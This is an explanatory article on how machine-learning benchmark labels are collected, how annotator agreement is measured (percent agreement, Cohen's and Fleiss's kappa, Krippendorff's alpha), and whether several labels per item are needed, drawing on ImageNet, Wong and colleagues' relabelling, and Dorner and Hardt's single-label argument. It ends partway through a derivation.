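# Annotator agreement and multiple labels in machine-learning benchmarks, and whether they are needed

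## How test labels are made and how agreement is measured

A machine-learning benchmark is a shared test for models, with a fixed set of examples, a correct answer for each, and a rule for scoring a model's answers. People supply most of the correct answers. They make mistakes and read borderline cases differently, so benchmark builders usually ask several people to label the same example, check how often they agree, and merge their answers into a single label.

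Three labels per example cost about three times as much as one, and researchers disagree about whether the expense is needed. Some think a benchmark can't be trusted unless its annotators largely agree. Recent theoretical work finds instead that collecting one error-prone label on each of many more examples can be a better way to identify the stronger of two models. Others would collect far more labels per example than is usual and never merge them, because careful people can disagree about an example without anyone being mistaken. This section describes the usual labeling procedure and the statistics used to measure agreement.

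### Scores and rankings

Since the late 1980s, machine-learning researchers have split their labelled data into a training set, which model builders may use however they like, and a test set, which is the same for every model being measured. Each example in the test set is an item, and each person who labels items is an annotator. The gold label is the one label per item that the benchmark's builders treat as correct. A model's score is usually its accuracy, the share of items on which its answer matches the gold label. Sorting the models by score gives the ranking, which many benchmarks publish as a leaderboard.

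MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces its leaderboard from February 1999, on which a simple linear classifier got 12.0% of the test images wrong and the best entry, a combination of neural networks, got 0.7% wrong. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers consider MNIST solved. A model with that accuracy gets about 13 of the 10,000 test images wrong, so a dozen wrong gold labels could account for nearly all of its errors.

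Wrong labels can change models' scores without changing their ranking. Suppose model X truly answers 90% of a set of yes/no items correctly and model Y 80%, and one gold label in ten is wrong, with the errors unrelated to how either model answers. X matches the gold label on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9, plus 0.1 × 0.1 where X and the label are both wrong), and Y matches it on 74%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from ten points to eight, but X is still ahead. Errors like these, which favour no model, are called random label errors. Systematic label errors follow a pattern, for instance when annotators regularly mistake one breed of dog for another. A model that makes the same mistake gains points for it, so the ranking may be wrong too.

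Absolute scores depend on the particular test set, even when its builders take great care. A team led by Benjamin Recht rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks following the original procedure, and every model's accuracy fell, by an amount that *Datasets* equates with about five years of progress in the field. Models that had done better on the old test still tended to do better on the new one. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt concludes that benchmarks contribute to science mainly by ranking models, not by measuring their accuracy. On that view, gold labels don't have to be as reliable as they would if the goal were to measure how often a model is right.

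### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs that was central to the advances in image recognition during the 2010s. Deng, Dong and colleagues (*ImageNet*, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a tree, with "Burmese cat" below "cat". They aimed to cover most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun categories, with 500 to 1,000 images in each. By 2009 they had collected 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories.

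They started by sending each category's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand or so results per query, so they added queries that included a parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After they removed duplicates, an average category had more than 10,000 candidate images. Only about 10% of image search results at the time showed what the searcher had asked for, so most of the candidates were useless. The query also determined each image's proposed label before any annotator had seen the image.

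Deng and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to filter the candidate images. Workers saw batches of images with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and they marked whether each image contained an object of that category. The instructions encouraged them to say yes even if the object was partly hidden, or if the scene was cluttered or held several objects. According to *Datasets*, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part over several years.

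Deng and colleagues collected several independent votes per image because some workers ignored the instructions and honest workers disagreed, especially over narrow categories. They kept an image only if a convincing majority of workers voted for it, and the number of votes this took depended on the category. For each category, they first had at least ten workers vote on every image in a sample. From these votes they estimated how likely an image was to be good, given each combination of early yes and no answers. The estimates for two of the categories were as follows.

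| Yes votes | No votes | Probability that the image shows a cat | Probability that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

For the remaining images in the category, workers kept voting until the estimate passed a threshold fixed in advance. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, two yes votes would be enough to accept an image as a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. The number of labels per image therefore varies across ImageNet. In some categories no image received a majority of yes votes, which Deng and colleagues took as a sign that the category is hard to illustrate with photographs.

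To check the result, they drew 80 categories at random from different depths of the mammal and vehicle branches and had a separate group of people verify the images. On average, a category's precision, the share of its accepted images that contain the named object, was 99.7%.

When researchers say "ImageNet", they usually mean the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a smaller benchmark drawn from the database and used in an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose 1,000 categories, took the training images directly from ImageNet, and collected new test images using the same search and voting methods as ImageNet. From 2012, the image classification task had about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images for use during development, and 100,000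 test images. The organisers kept the test labels hidden in every year but the first, and entrants sent their models' answers to a server for scoring.

Russakovsky and colleagues expected the 99.7% to hold for the test images and checked 1,500 of them by hand. They found five errors, which again gives 99.7%. Five errors in 1,500 are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.1% to 0.8%, or roughly 100 to 800 wrong labels in the whole test set. The figure also doesn't show whether another of the 1,000 labels would fit an image just as well, because no worker had to choose between categories. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) documents this weakness at length.

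Other well-known benchmarks also had more than one person judge each item. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024), which argues against this practice, lists several. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, the researchers verified labels that others had assigned. Three language benchmarks took a majority vote on each item: SST, on the sentiment of film reviews, and SICK and MNLI, where the main task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Builders of medical datasets often take a majority vote of radiologists or sonographers. Test sets commonly get more labels per item than training sets because builders want the labels they score against to be cleaner.

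### Percent agreement and kappa

Researchers collect several labels per item either to merge them, which requires several labels on every item, or to measure agreement, which requires them only on a sample. In computational linguistics, one annotator usually labels most of the data and several label a small subset, and researchers take agreement on the subset as evidence about the rest. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) surveys the statistics used to measure this agreement. If people working separately from the same written instructions produce the same labels, they have probably understood the instructions in the same way, and other annotators could repeat the work. Annotators who discuss the hard cases and then vote may produce good labels, but their agreement is not evidence that others could repeat the work, because they did not label separately.

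The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Two people who pick at random between two categories will agree half the time, and among three categories a third of the time, so a scheme with fewer categories can score higher even if its annotators are no more reliable. Chance agreement also rises when the categories are uneven. If 95% of items belong to one of two categories and both annotators guess in those proportions, they will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

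Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the highest agreement beyond chance that two annotators could reach, and the numerator is the agreement beyond chance they did reach. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and negative values are possible. The chance term is the sum, over all categories, of the proportion of items one annotator put in the category multiplied by the proportion the other put there.

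Suppose two annotators look at 100 images and say whether each contains a bird. Both say yes to 45 images and both say no to 35. On 10 images only the first says yes, and on another 10 only the second does. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each annotator says yes 55 times and no 45 times, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60.

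Most images in a second set of 100 contain birds. Both annotators say yes to 85 images and both say no to 5, with 5 disagreements in each direction. Observed agreement rises to 0.90. But each annotator now says yes 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

The annotators agree more often on the second set, but kappa is lower because they agree less about which images have no bird, the rare category. Each annotator found ten such images in the second set, and the other annotator agreed on only five of them. In the first set, each found 45 and the other agreed on 35. An annotator who said yes to every image without looking would agree with either careful annotator on 90 images of the second set, as often as the careful annotators agree with each other, but kappa for that pairing would be 0. When most images belong to one category, a high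 percentage of agreement is therefore weak evidence that annotators can tell the categories apart. Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that when one category is rare and disagreements are few, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator confirms.

Whether the low value should worry a benchmark's builder depends on the benchmark's purpose. Most labels in the second set may well be right, and Artstein and Poesio accept that labels on skewed data can be accurate even when the coefficient is poor. The low value might be tolerable for a score averaged over all the images, but not for a test of whether models notice the absence of birds, because that score depends on the ten or so labels that the annotators could not agree about.

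With three or more annotators, researchers count the pairs that agree. If three people split two to one on an item, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the item's agreement is 0.33. The "kappa" reported for several annotators is often Fleiss's kappa, which computes chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own proportions. The two seldom differ by much in practice.

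### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels, but it is calculated from disagreement. It equals 1 minus the average disagreement between labels given to the same item, divided by the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled randomly among the items. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them. Fourteen of the twenty labels are zeros, so random shuffling would already produce agreement on about 56% of items, and alpha is 0.095.

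Alpha is popular for messy data because it works with any number of annotators, even when some skip items. It also lets the researcher decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a five-point scale, a disagreement between 4 and 5 can count less than one between 1 and 5. Krippendorff shows the effect of this choice on one set of 41 labels by four observers on twelve items. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as equally spaced numbers.

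### Where the thresholds come from

Those three values fall on both sides of 0.8, the best-known threshold in the field. By custom, a kappa or alpha above 0.8 counts as good reliability, and a value between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. The numbers come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as newspaper articles. According to Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Krippendorff had observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be statistically significant if the coding had a reliability below 0.8. Jean Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics in an influential 1996 article. Krippendorff had been tentative about 0.67, and he later called even 0.8 a rather low standard.

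Medicine has a more lenient convention. Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 to call values from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, from 0.6 to 0.8 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. By their labels, both sets of bird images have moderate agreement, one at the top of the range and the other near the bottom, while a computational linguist who followed the 1980 rule would reject both. Artstein and Poesio reviewed a decade of practice and concluded that deciding how much agreement is adequate remained "little more than a black art".

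Reidsma and Carletta objected more basically that the thresholds were not derived for training or testing models. They simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels to varying degrees, trained a neural network on 2,000 items, and scored it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels. When the corruption was random, the network's score against the corrupted labels was too low, because the network was sometimes right where the label was wrong. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappa its score against the corrupted labels was too high. If the input carried only weak information about the true label, this inflation could occur at a kappa above 0.8. The simulation is simple (one input feature, five possible labels), but it shows that the same kappa can accompany harmless errors or misleading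 ones.

Agreement is no guarantee of truth either. Two annotators may share a misconception, and then they will agree perfectly and both be wrong.

### What a majority vote adds

Let q be label accuracy, the probability that one annotator labels an item correctly, and let K be the number of labels per item. If the item has two possible labels, K is odd and the annotators err independently of one another, the chance that the majority is right is the sum, over every number j of correct votes greater than K/2, of

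C(K, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(K − j)

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the K annotators are the correct ones. For three annotators this reduces to 3q² − 2q³. With q = 0.8, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the vote gives the correct label 89.6% of the time.

| Label accuracy q | One label | Majority of three | Majority of five |
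|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Each additional pair of votes costs the same but improves accuracy less. At q = 0.8, the second and third votes together add 9.6 percentage points, and the fourth and fifth add 4.6. A test set of N items with K labels each needs B = N × K labels, so 30,000 labels are enough for 10,000 items with three votes each or 30,000 items with one. With more than two classes, builders usually take the most common label, and its accuracy then depends on how the wrong votes are spread over the other classes.

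If workers vote independently, and are as reliable when they say yes as when they say no, ImageNet's table of early votes gives a rough estimate of q, their accuracy, of about 0.87 for "cat" and 0.70 for "Burmese cat". A majority of three would then be right about 95% of the time on cats, but a majority of five would be right only about 84% of the time on Burmese cats. Deng and colleagues let the number of votes vary because of such differences.

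Under the same model, kappa is (2q − 1)² for two independent annotators of accuracy q and two equally common categories. Annotators who are right 80% of the time have a kappa of only 0.36, far below every usual threshold in linguistics, but a majority of five such people is right 94% of the time. To reach a kappa of 0.8, each annotator would have to be right nearly 95% of the time. A low kappa describes the individual labels, so a label merged from several annotators can still be much more accurate.

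That holds only if q is above one half on each item. At q = 0.4, the majority of three votes is right only 35.2% of the time, less often than a single vote, and each further pair of votes makes the majority less likely to be right. Average accuracy can hide differences between items. If annotators are always right on half of a test set and right 60% of the time on the other half, their average accuracy is 0.8, but three votes raise it to only 82.4%, well short of the 89.6% in the table. Dorner and Hardt point out that voting improves nothing in the extreme case where everyone gets certain items right and everyone gets the others wrong. Annotators' errors may also not be independent. If thirty workers all think that a Burmese cat is any brown cat, they will unanimously label brown cats of other breeds as Burmese.

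## The case for several labels and high agreement

Researchers who insist on several labels and high agreement mainly want the gold labels to be reproducible. A second group of annotators working from the same instructions should produce nearly the same labels. Otherwise, a model's score depends partly on who did the labelling, and it is hard to say what the score measures. These researchers know that a vote cannot correct a mistake all the annotators share.

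### Labels that other people would reproduce

This argument took hold in computational linguistics in the 1990s, when many researchers were studying the structure of conversation. They had to judge such things as where one topic ends and the next begins, and they often defended these judgments by printing a few examples and hoping readers would find them plausible. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, objected that nobody could replicate such research unless different people agreed on the judgments. She reviewed four ways in which recent studies had reported agreement and found that none corrected for chance and that nobody could compare the resulting figures. She recommended the kappa statistic, which does correct for chance. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave her article its 25-year Test-of-Time Award in 2021.

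Carletta also argued that subjective labelling has no real experts, and that what matters is how well newcomers can label from the written instructions. Artstein and Poesio warn that long-term collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research, in which case an outsider with the same instructions could not reproduce their labels. Following Krippendorff, they say a sound test of agreement needs three or more annotators, chosen by stated criteria, who work separately from instructions fixed in advance. Many projects break the last condition by adding rules during labelling.

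In this argument, agreement is a minimum requirement. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses, whose contradictions make it hard for a third party to tell what happened. When annotators contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the categories don't suit the data, so heavy disagreement shows that something needs fixing.

Artstein and Poesio's survey describes a case in which low agreement led researchers to change the task. DAMSL, a scheme for labelling what speakers do with each utterance, let annotators mark several functions at once, so one remark could be both a statement and an acknowledgment. In an early test, kappa was 0.76 for whether an utterance was an answer, 0.42 for whether it expressed agreement, and 0.15 for whether it committed the speaker to a future action. Another team, with different instructions and conversations, got 0.54 for expressing agreement.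 Many researchers then went back to one label per utterance, and a version with 42 labels reached 0.80. When a later group allowed several labels again, they came close to 0.80 only by merging the labels into five broad classes.

A model's accuracy on the category with a kappa of 0.15 would have depended heavily on whose labels the builders used, so dropping that category was reasonable. But merging categories also raises agreement by making the annotators' task easier, and a test with five broad classes can't show whether a model draws the finer distinctions. Artstein and Poesio accept this trade-off. They want schemes that others can repeat but that are still detailed enough to be useful, so they permit expert annotators, where Carletta preferred newcomers.

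### Slips, vague instructions and real ambiguity

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, applied the argument to test sets for language models. They wanted every test item to have a reliably correct label, and wrote that a label may not be reliably correct because the annotator was careless, the instructions were too vague to settle the item, or the item has more than one reasonable answer. As an example of the last, they noted that most speakers of American English would say "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does.

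Bowman and Dahl think that several labels per item largely correct for careless annotation, and that careful planning and a pilot study largely prevent vague instructions. Real ambiguity is harder to handle. A benchmark builder can discard the ambiguous items, or keep them and give up the single gold label, which requires many more labels per item.

Bowman and Dahl thought ambiguous items were especially harmful to comparisons between models and people. A model trained on a benchmark's data can learn which answer most annotators usually give, while each annotator reports only their own reading. If the test set contains many ambiguous items, the model can outscore every individual annotator without understanding the text any better. Bowman and Dahl cite earlier findings that about 20% of the examples in several sentence-inference datasets were significantly ambiguous, and that 36% of the short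 answers annotators gave for Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, differed significantly from the majority answer.

Bowman and Dahl also wanted much larger test sets. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. More items and more labels per item compete for the same budget. At 45 seconds a label and 15 dollars an hour, assumptions they called very optimistic, ten labels on each of 500,000 items would take 62,500 hours and cost about $940,000. Writing the items, at a minute each, would add about $125,000. They thought a well-funded field could sometimes pay this, and that it should weigh the price against the research time and computing power it wastes on benchmarks that can't measure progress. They conceded that such spending would be rare and would favour a few tasks and widely studied languages.

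### Better labels for the test set than for the training set

Extra care in labeling costs less on a test set because test sets are smaller. ImageNet's competition had nearly thirteen times as many training images as test images, so adding a label to every test image would cost less than a tenth as much as adding one to every training image. Mistakes in a test set also directly affect the score, whereas a model trained on many items can often learn well despite scattered mistakes.

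Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two image test sets and found the fall in accuracy described earlier. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they suggested that future builders use a separate, more expensive process for the test set, with expert annotators. This would break machine-learning theory's usual assumption that training and test data come from the same procedure, but the labels would be correct more often and the images could be more varied. They based this suggestion on experience and did not compare expert labels with crowd labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) later added some support in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, where they relabelled ImageNet's validation images more carefully and found that recent models had improved substantially less than the original labels suggested.

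Expert labels could let a benchmark include more varied images. Untrained workers disagree about hard images, so a builder who relies on them and wants correct labels tends to keep only the images on which they agree, which makes the test easier. To measure how much easier, Recht and colleagues showed each candidate image to at least ten workers and recorded the share who selected it as an example of its class. They built three test sets from the same pool using different selection rules and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. They then compared models' accuracy on each set with accuracy on the original validation set, whose images the workers selected 71% of the time.

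| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in model accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the spread of shares in the original set | 73% | −11.8 |
| Take images selected by at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| Take the images selected most often | 93% | +2.1 |

Scores under the strictest and loosest rules for choosing items differ by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding the oldest and a few built to match it. Because all three sets had correct labels, choosing items for high agreement can change scores without making the labels more accurate. Raising agreement through better instructions or better annotators does not have this drawback.

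### Where three to five labels came from

These arguments don't establish how many labels an item needs. Benchmark builders often settle on three or five, and the best-known support for such small numbers comes from Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008). In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, they tested whether anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk could replace the experts who had labelled the field's datasets. For each of five language tasks, they collected ten labels per item and compared them with existing expert labels. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

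In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative each headline was overall. A single worker's ratings correlated less well with the experts' ratings than one expert's did. Averaging several workers' ratings helped, and across the seven ratings it took four workers, on average, to match one expert. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven, surprise took nine, and even ten did not match an expert for fear.

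Workers also did well on the other tasks. The majority vote of ten workers on whether one sentence follows from another matched the gold label 89.7% of the time, close to the 91% and 96% agreement that earlier studies had reported among experts. When workers chose which meaning of "president" a passage used, the majority differed from the gold label on one of 177 items. They had voted nine to one against that gold label, which turned out to be wrong.

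According to Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, several early studies concluded that a few non-expert labels, when merged, are roughly equal to an expert's, and collecting and merging a few labels gradually became the standard way to produce gold labels. They cite a survey of papers at a major language-processing conference, which found that 57% of the experiments in which people judged competing models collected exactly three judgments per item.

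Snow and colleagues measured how closely merged labels match an expert's, and they showed on the emotion task that a classifier trained on workers' labels could do as well as one trained on experts' labels. They did not study how many labels a test set needs to rank models correctly. The average of four labels also comes from ratings of emotion in headlines, and the number needed ranged from two to more than ten within that task.

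### Relabelling nine test sets

Wong and colleagues tested whether a majority vote of five annotators is reproducible. They started from a project by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, who had looked for wrong labels in ten well-known test sets. An algorithm picked out the items most likely to have a wrong label and proposed an alternative for each. For each item, five Mechanical Turk workers then chose the original label, the alternative, both or neither. The original label stood if at least three workers chose it alone.

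For nine of the ten test sets, Wong and colleagues sent the same items to five new workers, took a second majority vote on whether the original label was correct, and measured agreement between the two votes with Krippendorff's alpha. They also ran a pilot in which two groups of five workers each judged a random sample of about 100 items from each test set. These workers held Amazon's "masters" qualification, had completed at least 100,000 tasks and had a 90% approval rate.

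| Test set | Items relabelled | Alpha between majority votes, ordinary workers | Alpha between majority votes, highly qualified workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (topics of online posts) | 93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Amazon (sentiment of reviews) | 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 1,310 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny images) | 275 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
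| CIFAR-100 (tiny images) | 2,235 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 400 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

For the three text datasets, alpha with ordinary workers did not differ significantly from zero. The two votes on IMDB matched on 59.0% of items, when chance would have produced 55.9%. Alpha was higher on the image datasets, but never reached 0.6, the cutoff Wong and colleagues borrowed from medicine. Voting could do little for the text items because individual workers barely agreed with one another. With the highly qualified workers, alpha rose on every test set and passed 0.6 on four of them, though it barely rose on ImageNet. Wong and colleagues concluded that merging labels can't make up for poor labelling.

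These figures describe only the items the algorithm chose because their labels looked wrong, not the nine test sets as a whole. Such items are also hard for people. MNIST contributed 100 of its 10,000 test images, and two groups of workers would surely agree on nearly all the rest. Wong and colleagues state this limitation in the paper, but the shorter abstract on the conference page for *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* omits it, so someone who reads only that abstract could conclude that the labels of three famous benchmarks are random.

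Two other details weaken the result somewhat. Northcutt and colleagues showed their workers example images or texts for some of the tasks. Wong and colleagues could not obtain these examples and reported results without them, and on ImageNet their workers agreed with one another much less (alpha 0.22) than Northcutt's had (0.47). Part of the mismatch between the two votes may therefore come from the change in the task. The pilot compared two groups who did the same task under the same conditions, so some of its improvement may have nothing to do with the workers' qualifications. With only 100 items per test set, the small gains on CIFAR-10 and MNIST could also be chance, but the rise on Amazon reviews, from 0.07 to 0.64, is too large to dismiss as chance.

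The finding still matters for strong models. Once models answer nearly all the easy items correctly, they differ mostly on the hard ones, where five ordinary workers may not be enough to establish the right answer.

### Whether human agreement is a ceiling for models

Many researchers have also concluded that annotator agreement sets an upper limit on how well a model can do on a benchmark. If so, a benchmark can't measure further improvement once models reach that limit.

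The belief has influenced which benchmarks exist. SimLex-999, published by Felix Hill and colleagues in 2015, tests how well models judge the similarity in meaning between pairs of words. Hill and colleagues wrote in the abstract that automatic methods had already reached the "inter-annotator agreement ceiling" on older tests of word similarity, whereas the best models fell well below it on theirs, which left room to measure progress. They also wanted to test similarity in meaning apart from looser association, but the ceiling was part of the case for paying for new labels. A related comparison affected SuperGLUE, a set of language tests from 2019. According to Bowman and Dahl, its organisers left out most of the tasks researchers had proposed because BERT, a language model from 2018, already did at least as well as a majority vote of crowd workers.

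Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, argue that agreement between annotators is not an upper limit on a model's performance. Suppose two annotators each label yes/no items correctly 80% of the time and err independently. They agree when both are right (64% of items) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree on 68%. A model that is always right agrees with either annotator on 80% of items, well above 68%. A model that agrees with each of them on 68%, and whose errors are independent of theirs, is right only 80% of the time, the same as each annotator, and could still improve a great deal.

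Richie and colleagues showed the same effect with a trained model. They simulated items with a single numeric feature, which set the probability that each of two simulated annotators would label an item positive. Both annotators labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled half of 1,000 training items. A simple classifier trained on those 1,000 labels then labelled the test items. Over 100 runs, the classifier's average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16. On F1, which balances missed positives against false ones, the classifier scored 0.67 and the annotators 0.58. The classifier agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other because it always gave the more likely label, while they sometimes gave the less likely one.

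Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. In some versions the annotators had different thresholds for a positive label, or were more consistent. In others the classifier lacked a feature that the annotators used, or was as inconsistent as they were. The classifier beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. All eight exceptions involved a missing feature, and in seven of them the classifier was also inconsistent. The eighth had consistent annotators with the same threshold and a classifier that lacked the most information. Richie and colleagues suspect that this resembles the situation of most older systems, which had far less information than people did about the texts they labelled, and that these systems' low scores made the annotators' agreement look like a real ceiling.

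Real systems have also scored higher than their annotators' agreement. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Cohen, who found 20 such systems in six papers, on tasks that included picking out medical terms in clinical notes and detecting deception. Boguslav and Cohen also looked for evidence that agreement sets a ceiling on performance, with help from a professional search service, and found none.

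The accuracy of the gold label does set a limit, because a model whose errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors can't be expected to score above it. In the example, a perfect model would score 80% against one annotator's labels and about 94% against a majority of five, which is a reason to collect more labels if the benchmark is meant to measure how good a model is. A score above human agreement is also weak evidence that a benchmark is finished. Bowman and Dahl are right that a model can reach such a score by learning which answers annotators favour, but it can also do so by being right more often than any one annotator, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

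### From agreement to quality

Agreement is most commonly used to certify labels as good enough to use if kappa is above 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta tested this inference with the simulation described earlier, in which random errors did little harm, but an overused label could inflate a classifier's score even at a kappa above 0.8 when the input was only weakly related to the label. With a moderate or strong relationship, inflation began at kappa values that linguists usually tolerate, and with a very strong one, it began only below about 0.55. Benchmark builders rarely know in advance how strong the relationship is, so no fixed threshold can rule out the problem.

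Overusing a label is a common human error. Reidsma and Carletta note that "yeah" in conversation can mean that the listener agrees or only that she is listening, and an annotator may habitually choose one meaning. They propose a check that needs only the items on which two annotators differ. If the errors are random, one annotator's label on those items should not predict the other's, but it will if one annotator regularly marks rhetorical questions as yes/no questions. They warn that the check can miss patterns, for instance when too few items have two labels.

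Measuring agreement also cannot reveal an error that all the annotators make, because they don't disagree on those items. Suppose 50 of 1,000 film reviews are sarcastic and every annotator takes them literally. Kappa could be close to 1. A model that labeled every review correctly would score 95%, while a model that took the sarcastic reviews literally and got the rest right would score 100%.

In their survey, Artstein and Poesio accepted Reidsma and Carletta's point that kappa poorly predicts whether a classifier can learn from a set of labels, but replied that researchers measure agreement to find out whether the labels capture something observable. A classifier may learn a pattern from unreliable labels, but somebody still has to show that the pattern means anything. This is a strong reply for a benchmark that claims to test understanding or sentiment, because that claim depends on what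 the labels mean. It doesn't justify the kappa threshold, and Artstein and Poesio did not try to. In their own projects, only values above 0.8 had gone with labels of reasonable quality, but they knew of useful datasets at 0.7 and opposed making any value a condition of publication. They asked researchers to report how many annotators took part and whether they worked separately, and to print a table of which labels the annotators confused.

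## The case for one label per item

The arguments for high agreement mostly concern what a label means and whether other people would reproduce it. Dorner and Hardt asked the narrower question of how to spend a fixed labelling budget when a benchmark only has to show which of two models is more accurate. The builder could buy several labels for each of a few items, or one label for each of many. Dorner and Hardt proved that single labels give the better model the best chance of scoring higher, provided that the budget is large enough and the annotators' errors don't favour the worse model.

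Researchers had already studied this choice for training data, with mixed results. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 paper by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, who found that some decision-tree methods learned more from many labels per item when the labels were very noisy, and a 2021 paper by Chen, Yu and Bowman, who found the opposite for language models at realistic levels of noise. Test sets pose a simpler problem, because no model is supposed to learn from them and their labels only have to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

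### Rankings instead of scores

Dorner and Hardt's question matters most if the purpose of a benchmark is to rank models, and Hardt has argued that it is. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he recalls that statisticians advised researchers to lock their test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tuned models against them for years. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they broke the rules of statistics and the field progressed anyway. He puts rankings first because they carry over from one dataset to another much better than accuracies do. Accuracy fell by nearly 12 points on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set, so a builder who pays extra annotators to remove a few points of label error seems to be refining a number that will not hold on other datasets.

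Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, develops the argument in a book with the same title as the essay, published by Princeton University Press on 6 October 2026. Its chapter on labelling and annotation covers annotator errors and agreement, the effect of label errors on comparisons between models, quantity versus quality, and the resilience of rankings. According to the chapter summary, "conventional wisdom clouds the subtle role that annotation plays for benchmarking". Hardt's research group concludes in the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that a builder with unreliable annotators should collect only one noisy label per item.

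Hardt does not trust every ranking, though. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. His essay gives two reasons to doubt the rankings of large language models, and extra labels would address neither. First, these models train on enormous amounts of web text, so a weaker model may do well because it happened to see more material like the test. Second, many language-model benchmarks combine results on many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can then change the order of the strongest ones.

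### How wrong labels shrink the gap

A benchmark has to distinguish two models that answer yes/no questions, one with accuracy p and a better one with accuracy p + ε. Its builder has a budget of B labels, collects K labels on each of N = B/K items, merges them by majority vote, and declares the model with the higher score the winner. Items and annotators are drawn at random from large populations, and the builder does not know in advance which models people will compare. In the simplest version, the two models and the annotators all make errors independently, and every label is right with the same probability q, above one half.

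If two models give the same answer to an item, the item doesn't affect the difference between their scores, whatever its label. If they give different answers to a yes/no item, one of them must be right, and the label determines which one gets the point. So each item changes the better model's lead over the other by +1, −1, or 0.

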